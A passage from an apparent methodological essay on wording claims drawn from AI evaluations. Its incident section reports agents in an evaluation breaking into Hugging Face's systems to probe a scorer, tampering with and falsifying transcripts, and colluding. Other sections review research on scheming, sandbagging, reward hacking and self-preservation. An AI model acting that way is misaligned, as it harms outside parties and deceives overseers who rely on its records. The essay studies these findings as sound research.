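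The experiment measures what models produce, so it can't distinguish a tendency to favour complicated hypotheses from a failure to find simple ones. It also used formal logic, which is quite different from summarising conversations. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a fluent summary is the shortest adequate one. She can ask for several summaries, including some from different language models, and keep those that best predict the held-back cases.

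### Testing developers on their own models

Developers also predict how their models will behave, at least implicitly, whenever they claim that a model is safe to release. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes testing how well they do this. In his example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator, which then builds new tests of the same general type but with more varied inputs. The regulator describes these tests in detail to the developer, who works in a monitored setting and cannot run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results.

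A developer who does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how the results generalise. The regulator could then ask for more testing, attach conditions to the release or delay it. Chan leaves open which response would be appropriate.

How good a set of predictions looks depends on what counts as chance. Chan uses 50% for yes-or-no questions, but if the model fails nine tests in ten, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. He also suggests a better standard, a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The results of *Strangers to Themselves* suggest also giving the control group other models' scores on the same tests. A developer who predicts no better than that group may understand only how AI models behave in general.

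The test would also have to be fairly large. If the control group is right 60% of the time and the developer's true accuracy is 70%, the regulator needs about 140 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. That is a lot if each question involves a long task for an AI agent.

Chan also notes that the regulator has to restrict what the developer knows and does, but not so tightly that the developer can't predict even a model it understands well. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, but if the regulator punishes only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or looking for developers who consistently overestimate. Another option is to ask for probabilities and score them by code length, as in the table at the start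 of this section. A developer then gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes, and the regulator can apply extra caution when it decides about the release.

Chan's most basic doubt is whether the exercise is worth doing. A regulator that can afford a new set of tests could run them and look at the results instead of asking for predictions. But that would show only how the model does on those tests. The predictions matter because users will bring cases that neither set contains, and for those the regulator has to rely on the developer's understanding. It may also be that nobody can predict such results well, in which case comparing developers would reveal little. Chan suggests that developers start with low-stakes trials inside their own companies, where they can vary how much time and information the predictors get.

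## What reviews of published evaluations and incident investigations found

Until regulators run a test like Chan's, readers have to judge evaluations by what the evaluators publish. Several researchers have read published evaluations to see how well the claims match the evidence. They mostly looked for gaps, such as missing definitions, missing error estimates and untested rival explanations. None measured how often claims about AI behaviour are false. A gap is a reason to doubt a claim, but the claim may still be true.

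### Academic benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well 445 benchmarks support claims about the abilities they are supposed to measure. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences found 2,189 candidates. A language model, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, one expert filled in a fixed questionnaire.

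| What the authors of the benchmark did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used a widely agreed definition | about 41% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
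| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The figure for random sampling matters most for behavioural generalisations, because intervals for untested questions depend on random sampling. At least 27% used data that happened to be readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will cope with larger numbers. The exam always combined hard reasoning with easy arithmetic, just as the constructed example always combined medical questions with angry users.

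The percentages are fairly rough. A second expert coded 46 of the papers, and agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 out of 1. For a yes-or-no question, that means two experts gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The experts could code only what authors wrote, so they would have missed any who chose their items carefully without saying so.

Bean and colleagues also report that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. This is weaker evidence of poor quality than it seems, because a paper with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of their eight recommendations would meet all eight only 17% of the time.

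### Company safety reports

The review covered only conference papers, so it missed most of the evaluations that developers cite when they release a model. In 2025 a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety claims read reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three companies had tested whether new models could help someone make biological weapons or hack computers. The researcher mainly complained that the companies usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety.

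OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't say which scores would have shown that they already could. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Its hacking results were low enough to suggest safety, although Google DeepMind set no explicit threshold for them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant.

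An expert-level score could mean that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, or that it knows the theory but couldn't guide anyone through the practical work. A company that wants readers to accept the second description needs a test that can tell the two apart, and it should state the result it expects under each description before running the test.

The researcher also argued that companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous version, but outside evaluators had already obtained 0.51 with the previous version. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own AI research test, then allowed the model several attempts and revised the score to about 0.72. The higher score was a real improvement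 in practice, since users can also try several times and keep the best result.

This was one person's reading, without a coding scheme, and the researcher admitted to cherry-picking the examples of bad testing. It shows that these problems occurred, but not how common they were. One reader replied that Anthropic's demanding thresholds were defensible because existing tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model could pass them and still be of little use to an attacker. That may be right, but Anthropic's report needed to include the argument. The reader also couldn't see why Anthropic considered one of its two new models potentially dangerous and the other safe.

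### Legal research tools

Claims about software for lawyers have been tested more directly. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Both companies' tools look up legal documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. Reynolds notes that the vendors based their claims on this design. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that none of the vendors had published measurements to support the claims.

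Magesh and colleagues wrote over 200 legal queries, registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported it. The three commercial tools they tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries. Lexis+ AI, the best of them, answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

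The third tool, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, 17%, but it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the queries. More than two in five of its complete answers therefore contained a hallucination, which readers would miss if they saw only the overall rate.

LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" slogan might still be true if it means only that the cited documents exist. In a trial query that Magesh and colleagues left out of their counts, Lexis+ AI cited a real case but gave a wrong answer, because it applied a legal standard for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer could easily take the slogan to mean that the answers are correct too.

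The measured rates may differ from those in ordinary legal work because the researchers designed their queries to find weaknesses. A measured rate of 17% also has an interval of about 12% to 23% from sampling error alone. Even so, a single confirmed hallucination refutes a vendor's claim that they never occur. The results supported the narrower claim that looking up documents reduces hallucinations, because all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did on its own.

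### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar criticism of safety researchers. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned over a hundred signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence of real language, but nobody had estimated how often she would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction that a second chimpanzee, Nim, had with his trainers, and found that they had been unconsciously prompting his signs. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs and consisted entirely of repeated requests for an orange.

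Summerfield and colleagues make four charges against scheming research:

- Researchers rely on anecdotes. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a test that blocks bots, and claimed to be blind. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.
- Studies often lack hypotheses and adequate controls. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. This fits "models follow instructions" just as well as it fits anything more worrying.
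- Researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so an alarming story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model that wavers between two desserts after conflicting information worries nobody, but Summerfield and colleagues consider this formally equivalent to many scheming results.
- Researchers use words such as "know" and "pretend" too freely. One study concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them, because they could tell which transcripts came from evaluations. A program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't thereby know whether its own computer is indoors.

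They answer eight objections they expected. One is that anecdotes are enough when the concern is a worst case. They reply that a single false statement could be deception or a mistake, just as a tennis player who makes one bad line call may not be cheating. This reply works well against claims about tendencies, but one well-documented success can still establish a capability. The TaskRabbit story doesn't establish even a capability, because the researcher did part of the work.

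Another objection is that catastrophic stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence. People can still take precautions on weak evidence without calling it strong. Summerfield and colleagues concede more to the objection that AI changes faster than chimpanzees do. They accept that researchers should sometimes publish early, because waiting for every control condition could make a study obsolete.

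Some critics would say that scheming can be a way of following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues reply that such scheming would be much less worrying, since people could tell a compliant model to stop. The shutdown studies addressed part of this dispute by varying how clearly the instructions set priorities.

The critique has weaknesses. Summerfield and colleagues chose their examples without a sampling rule, and they say that not every criticism applies to every paper. They also contradict themselves about one result, reporting first that models mentioned their use of a hint in only 20% to 30% of cases, and later that models failed to mention it in 20% to 30% of cases.

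### The evidence for loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give verdicts on eight properties that could lead developers to lose control of an AI system. They made 25 assessments of 19 studies, because some studies covered several properties. For each assessment, three of the authors separately scored whether the study measured the right thing (construct validity), whether it covered enough of it (content validity) and whether its results would apply outside the test (external validity). Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

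Uuk and colleagues labelled a result "speculative" if any of its scores was "insufficient". Otherwise, they labelled it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on its direction, if two or more scores were "reasonable", and "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" if not. They then combined the results for each property. The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean "unlikely".

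| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Verdict under stricter / more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: acting autonomously towards goals | 3 / 0 | weakly plausible | speculative / highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: copying itself and keeping the copies running | 1 / 1 | speculative | speculative / weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 / 0 | weakly plausible | speculative / weakly plausible |
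| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | weakly plausible | speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training or tests score success | 2 / 0 | weakly plausible | speculative / weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | weakly plausible | speculative / weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | weakly implausible | highly implausible / weakly plausible |
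| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | weakly plausible | weakly plausible / highly plausible |

The same verdict can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Strategic deception, with seven studies, received the same label as goal misgeneralisation, with one. Only one assessment reached a "highly" verdict, for a study in which models failed tests of situational awareness. That verdict depended on two 2–1 votes, and one changed vote in either would have weakened it.

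The more generous verdict on strategic deception also seems to conflict with the paper's rules, under which a property can't be "highly plausible" if any study provides even weak evidence against it. One study provides such evidence, and more generous scoring wouldn't remove it.

All three scorers agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, largely because 78.7% of individual scores were "proceed with caution". Pairs of scorers agreed about 73% of the time, but scores this lopsided would produce about 64% agreement by chance. Another statistic, designed for lopsided data, was 0.67. All three scorers had ties to the Future of Life Institute and may have seen the same AI-written assessments, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

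Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. They searched only until August 2025 and assessed models released up to the middle of that year, so their verdicts don't cover models from 2026.

Uuk and colleagues cite *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues, with approval, and both reviews criticise the studies of instructed sandbagging and of recognising evaluation transcripts. But they disagree about particular papers. Uuk and colleagues rated construct validity as reasonable in a study where a simulated company assistant didn't report an unethical request during an audit. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model may not have considered the request unethical.

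No assessment received a rating of "reasonable" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers can't let a model copy itself across the internet as a test. Evidence from realistic conditions may therefore have to come from incidents.

### Inferring motives from an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. This gave outsiders far more to check than the companies' 2025 safety reports had. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

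Three investigators examined over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Almost all of this material came from one week. It was far too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The records give good reason to prefer this explanation. The agents could already generate the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore had little to gain from stealing answers, but details of the scorer could have helped them cheat. The records also fit poorly with a wish to find legitimate solutions, because many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible.

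The agents believed the scorer included a check that OpenAI hadn't implemented. Someone who knew only the actual scoring rule would have had trouble predicting what the agents did.

The investigators also looked at why agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the scorer and never about fooling people. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering. Earlier estimates that used looser criteria were around 50%, which shows that a count of motives can depend heavily on the coding rule.

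A third question is whether the agents wanted to help one another. The investigators found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, published a personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested the simpler explanation that each agent was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. The risky experiments are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score to lose. An agent that cared only about its own task would have given up little by agreeing.

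The evidence had other limits. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every falsification the investigators noticed was small. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators also say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their wording and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

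### What records and experiments can each show

Records of an incident can show behaviour that no experimenter scripted. The designers of the cybersecurity evaluation meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents divided up the work among themselves, which a test of single agents would have missed. The setting was still partly artificial, because it was an evaluation and some of its tasks were impossible by mistake.

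But the records can't show how often agents would behave like this. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators' transcripts cover only those that joined the shared message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack, but they recruited and instructed one another, so for estimating a rate they are closer to one observation than to 700.

Experimenters can change one condition and keep the rest the same. They could tell some agents truthfully how the scorer works and leave others to guess. If agents attack mainly to learn about the scorer, attacks should be much rarer in the first group. If they attack for some other reason, the information should make little difference. Experimenters could also give agents solvable versions of the same tasks to test whether agents cheat because the tasks are impossible.

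The investigators couldn't run such tests on the main model involved, because they had no access to it. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to find out whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigators would need to rerun the models to answer the first question, and probably the second. They would also need the incident records to choose which conditions to test, since an outsider would not have thought to vary the agents' false belief about the scorer.

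## How to state a generalisation in a report

An evaluator who can't run every test can still tell readers which conclusions depend on the tests that weren't run. Several organisations published guidance in 2026 on what an evaluation report should contain. Most of it is about documenting the test, with much less on how to word the conclusion when several descriptions fit the results.

### What current guidance asks for

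In its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, asks evaluators to disclose the evaluation's purpose and the context of use it is meant to inform, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for AI systems that do research, similarly recommends reporting the intended claim and the conditions under which it applies.

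ISED calls for confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, giving a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. This interval is for the model's underlying rate of correct answers on questions like these. ISED describes it as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions, but that range is about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 73% to 93%, because a second set of 100 questions would add its own sampling error.

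NIST AI 800-2, the US guide to automated benchmark tests, came out in January 2026 as an initial public draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives 31 March as the deadline for comments. The guide was apparently still a draft in July, when *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, linked to that version. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement doesn't mention rival descriptions.

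The International Network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, wrote its document to complement the NIST draft. The document tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, partly because this limits what they can claim afterwards. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, or propensity evaluations, such as tests of how often a model gives way to users.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results and shows what is missing from them. The software files each score under five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a part of the benchmark, and the scoring rule. These levels show that a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of MATH-500, as reported in one index.

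The software covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, reports lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases, but results reported by several organisations are a small and possibly unusual part of the collection.

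*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) does the most to match wording to evidence. It covers a different kind of study, in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure how well they perform. Its 33 guidelines replace "significant" and "non-significant" with "suggestive", "strong" and "very strong", and set a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new causal claims. They also include a template for stating a finding, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its interval, the comparison group, the period and the limits of generalisation. If a writer can't fill those slots, the claim usually goes beyond the evidence.

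Labels based on *p*-values would not help us choose between the four descriptions in the constructed example. The difference between 54 of 60 and 6 of 60 is far too large to be chance, so the evidence that the two groups differ would count as "very strong", but all four descriptions predict that difference.

Two other parts of the trial guidelines come closer to calling for rival descriptions. One tells researchers to state, before they collect data, the mechanism they expect, their assumptions and the ways the study could fail, because several mechanisms may explain the same result. Another tells them to try alternative analyses. The paper cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. This gives some support to reporting coarse claims that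 hold under several analyses, even when the exact numbers don't.

| Guidance | What it covers | Nearest thing to a list of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| ISED | AI evaluations in general | limits on where the results generalise |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | automated benchmarks | none mentioned in the announcement |
| International Network | automated capability tests | none, since interpretation is out of scope |
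| Reuel and colleagues | published benchmark results | none among the main groups of items |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | trials of people using AI | competing mechanisms and alternative analyses |
| Reynolds | chains of inference from tests to decisions | differences that could defeat the claim |

None of these includes an explicit instruction to list other descriptions that fit the same results. Reynolds comes closest, requiring a list of "defeaters", which are differences between the tested cases and the new ones that could change the result. A defeater such as "the new users are polite" identifies a missing test, but it doesn't show that the existing results fit two opposite predictions about polite users. An evaluator who uses this format still has to add the other descriptions herself.

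### Conditions a score must meet before it supports a claim

Much of this guidance borrows from educational testing, where validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Reynolds notes that the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka list internal, external, content, consequential and auxiliary conditions for drawing scientific conclusions from benchmarks. The trial guidelines use an overlapping list, which gives mixed results when applied to the constructed example:

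| Condition | What it asks | In the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the score measure what the claim names? | Yes for "drops a correct answer after an objection", doubtful for "sycophancy" |
| Internal validity | Did the named feature cause the difference? | Unknown, because subject and tone changed together |
| External validity | Which other cases does the result cover? | Similar cases from the same two sources, at most |
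| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the difference larger than chance would produce? | Yes, 90% against 10% |
| Transparency and repeatability | Can others check the work and repeat it? | Only if she shares the cases, settings and scoring rule |

Strength on one condition doesn't make up for weakness on another. More cases from the same two sources would improve the fourth row, which is already the strongest, but wouldn't improve the second.

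### Five fields and three labels

Reynolds describes the scope of a result with five fields:

- the object, meaning the exact system tested, including any search tools or human review
- the population, which is a rule for deciding which cases count
- the conditions, such as prompts, settings and the scorer
- the outcome recorded
- the period to which the claim applies

The evaluator fills in the fields twice, once for the cases she tested and once for the cases her claim covers. This makes it easier to notice differences between cases that share a label. A benchmark and a law firm may both involve "legal tasks", but the benchmark's tasks are short questions with the relevant text attached, while the firm's are open-ended requests that need live research.

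The evaluator then gives each claim one of three labels, using a rule she wrote down before seeing the results. "Supported" means the evidence meets the standard she set, "defeated" means the evidence counts against the claim by that standard, and "unresolved" means the evidence is missing or too imprecise to show either. The labels apply to individual claims, so a report on one system can use all three.

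In Reynolds's invented case, an Ontario law firm wants to use an AI application that drafts short memos on employment law, which a lawyer then reviews line by line. Some requests ask whether a termination clause is enforceable, and others ask how much notice an employer owes. The firm tests 200 requests of each type. The application drafts each memo twice, the second time with irrelevant cases placed near the top of its search results.

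A memo has a substantive defect if a citation doesn't lead to a source, if a cited passage doesn't support the point, or if the memo omits an authority that two lawyers listed independently. The firm will tolerate a defect rate of up to 3% after review. It counts the claim as supported if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that doesn't lead to a source. It counts the claim as defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or any such citation remains.

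| Request and search results | Defects in drafts | Defects after review | Bound on the final rate | Citations that lead nowhere | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | 0 | supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | 0 | unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | 2 | defeated |
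| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | 3 | defeated |

The bounds come from the same kind of exact calculation as the intervals for 54 of 60. A single defect separates "supported" from "unresolved" in the first two rows, so the labels can make similar results look very different. If no bad citations remain, the rule labels the claim "supported" at 0 or 1 defects in 200, "unresolved" at 2 to 10, and "defeated" at 11 or more. If the review process had a true defect rate of 1%, well within the firm's tolerance, the claim would be labelled "supported" only about 40% of the time. Reynolds therefore asks evaluators to publish the estimates and bounds along with the labels.

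The firm could try to resolve the second row with more cases. Eight more requests without a defect would bring the upper bound just below 3%. But if the firm keeps adding cases until the bound passes, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. The firm should decide the number of extra cases and the pass rule in advance.

The supported claim covers only termination-clause requests that meet the firm's written criteria and are handled with the same software and review procedure. The firm does not know whether the claim holds for a later version of the model, because it has not observed one. The 3% tolerance is the firm's own judgement of how much error it can accept, which no benchmark could have determined.

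### Why two supported steps may not support the chain

People often combine results from several studies into one argument. For example, they infer the quality of drafts from a benchmark score, then infer the quality of reviewed work from the quality of drafts. Reynolds's main point is that each step can have good support while the combined argument has none. This can happen in two ways.

There may be a gap between the steps. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from an application built on that model. A fifth of the final memos will still be defective if the application's search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and the lawyers check only the citations they see. Neither study would show this, because the benchmark didn't test search and the review study didn't count omissions.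 Comparing the five fields would reveal the gap, because the object and the outcome change between the two studies.

The steps can also match in all five fields and still fail. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos. The one with the higher benchmark score makes fewer errors, but its errors are mostly omissions, which reviewers tend to miss. The other mostly invents citations, which they nearly always catch. The following numbers are made up for illustration:

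| System | Defects in drafts | Defects that reviewers catch | Final defects predicted from the average | Actual final defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benchmark score | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Lower benchmark score | 40 | 39 | 4 | 1 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Applying this average to both systems predicts one final defect for the first and four for the second, but the actual counts are four and one. A firm with a 3% tolerance relying on that prediction would choose the system that fails.

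If *B* is the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final memo, the correct calculation is

P(*Z* given *B*) = Σ P(*Z* given *D* and *B*) × P(*D* given *B*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The review study supplies only P(*Z* given *D*), averaged over systems. Putting that into the formula works if the benchmark score adds no information about the final memo once the state of the draft is known. In the table it adds a lot. The evaluator needs some knowledge of how the systems fail to notice this, since the records of the two studies match.

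The constructed example could become part of such a chain. A clinic might reason that the model gives way on 90% of medical questions and nurses correct 80% of wrong replies, so patients will see a wrong reply in 18% of disputes. But the 90% figure comes only from angry users, and nurses may find it harder to spot an error that agrees with what a polite patient has just said.

Sometimes the easiest solution is to skip the chain of argument from the benchmark and test the model in the intended setting. The law firm's own test of 200 requests supports its decision in this way. Reynolds calls this "replacement", because direct evidence takes the place of the longer argument. The test doesn't confirm the benchmark's broader claim to predict behaviour, although a firm could easily mislabel it "local validation".

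### Wording for each strength of claim

In the constructed example, each kind of claim needs different wording, because each relies on more assumptions than the one before. Before the follow-up runs, an evaluator could write:

| Claim | Wording | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | "The model dropped its correct answer in 54 of 60 runs with medical questions and angry users." | an honest count and a working scorer |
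| Bounded forecast | "For new medical questions from the same file, with angry users, the estimated rate is 90% (95% interval, 80% to 96%)." | also, a random sample of questions and an unchanged model |
| Shared claim | "Under all four descriptions considered, the rate in an equal mix of the four combinations is between 30% and 70%." | also, a list that includes a description with the right overall rate |
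| Disputed claim | "The results don't show how the model treats polite users with medical questions. Two descriptions predict that it gives way 90% of the time, and two predict 10%." | an accurate account of what each description predicts |
| Motive | "The evaluation did not test why the model gives way." | nothing further, since it makes no claim about motive |

A report should include the competing predictions when it states a disputed claim. "More research is needed on polite users" is true, but it would be just as true if the evaluator expected a rate close to 10%, so readers can't learn from it what rate the evaluator expects.

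An evaluator who has run an experiment on motives can say more, but the safest wording describes what she changed and what happened. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could report that models took a forbidden shortcut more often when the official procedure stopped working. "The models wanted to finish the task" is an interpretation of that result, and a reader who doubts it can still use the result itself.

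### Generic sentences and words such as "likely"

People summarising a result often drop both the number and the scope and write that "the model is sycophantic". Linguists call such sentences generics. People accept the generic "Birds lay eggs" even though male birds and chicks don't lay eggs.

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman studied generic statements about invented animals in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010). People who read that "lorches have purple feathers" assumed that nearly all lorches had them, yet people also judged the sentence true when told that only 10% or 30% did. People accepted generic statements about dangerous or distinctive properties even more readily.

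If summaries of AI evaluations work the same way, an evaluator could sincerely write "the model gives way to users" after seeing it happen in 30% of runs, and her readers would expect it nearly every time. This would be especially likely with harmful behaviour. The experiments were about animals, so the size of the effect may differ for AI models, but reporting the count would remedy the problem and add few words, as in "the model gave way in 18 of 60 runs".

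Generics also leave readers to guess which cases the evaluator tested. A reader who sees "sycophantic" may think of flattery about a poem, when the tests covered disputes about medical facts.

Words for probability have a similar problem. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked members of the public what the panel's probability terms meant. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers tended to interpret the terms as less extreme than the panel intended, even when they had the definitions, and their interpretations varied a lot. The researchers suggested printing a numerical range next to each term.

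Readers could misread the labels "suggestive", "strong" and "very strong" in the same way, although the trial guidelines also require the exact *p*-value, effect size and interval. Readers could also mistake strong evidence for a strong tendency. With 100,000 runs, an evaluator could have very strong evidence that a model gives way 2% of the time. A report is clearer if it gives the rate first and then explains how well the evidence supports it.

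### The example's report before the follow-up runs

Suppose the evaluator in the constructed example drew 60 different questions at random from each source and ran each once. She has reason to choose a margin of 6 bits, because a margin of 3 bits gave different answers under equally sensible vocabularies. Her report could fit into a short table:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The model dropped its correct answer in 54 of 60 runs with medical questions and angry users, and in 6 of 60 with history questions and polite users. The results don't show whether the subject or the tone made the difference. |
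| Object | Model A, build 1, default settings, no hidden instructions |
| Population | Medical questions from a health service's complaints file, with angry users, and history questions from a school quiz, with polite users. The model had first answered every question correctly. |
| Conditions | The user disputes the answer once and gives no reason. |
| Outcome | Whether the model drops the correct answer |
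| Period | First week of March. The claims lapse when the developer changes the build. |
| Rivals | The model gives way (a) on medical questions, (b) to angry users, (c) only when both apply, or (d) when either applies. |
| Margin | 6 bits, chosen before the runs. Descriptions (a) and (b) are 5 bits shorter than (c) and (d). All four fit equally well, so the results themselves contribute nothing to this gap. |
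| Shared claims | The rate is about 90% for angry users with medical questions and 10% for polite users with history questions. In an equal mix of the four combinations, it is between 30% and 70%. |
| Disputed claims | Polite users, medical questions: 90% under (a) and (d), 10% under (b) and (c). Angry users, history questions: 90% under (b) and (d), 10% under (a) and (c). Without these descriptions, either rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. |
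| Not tested | Why the model gives way. Medical messages were also longer than history messages, so length could explain the difference. |
| Next test | Ten medical questions with polite users and ten history questions with angry users |

The note about message length covers a rival description that isn't on her list. She can't list every feature that happened to vary with subject and tone, but length is easy to measure and could plausibly matter. Mentioning it lets readers whose messages are short see that the results may not apply to them.

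### The same report after the follow-up runs

The evaluator now runs the twenty new cases. She takes fresh questions from the same two sources and rewrites only the user's tone. The model gives way on nine of the ten medical questions with polite users and on one of the ten history questions with angry users. Description (b) now trails (a) by about 51 bits, and (c) and (d) each trail it by about 30, so only (a) is within the margin. The object, conditions and outcome stay the same, and the rest of the report changes:

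| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The model dropped its correct answer in 63 of 70 runs with medical questions and 7 of 70 with history questions. The user's tone made no visible difference. Medical messages were longer, so length could still explain the result. |
| Population | Both subjects with both tones: 60 runs of each original combination and ten of each new one |
| Period | First and second weeks of March, same build |
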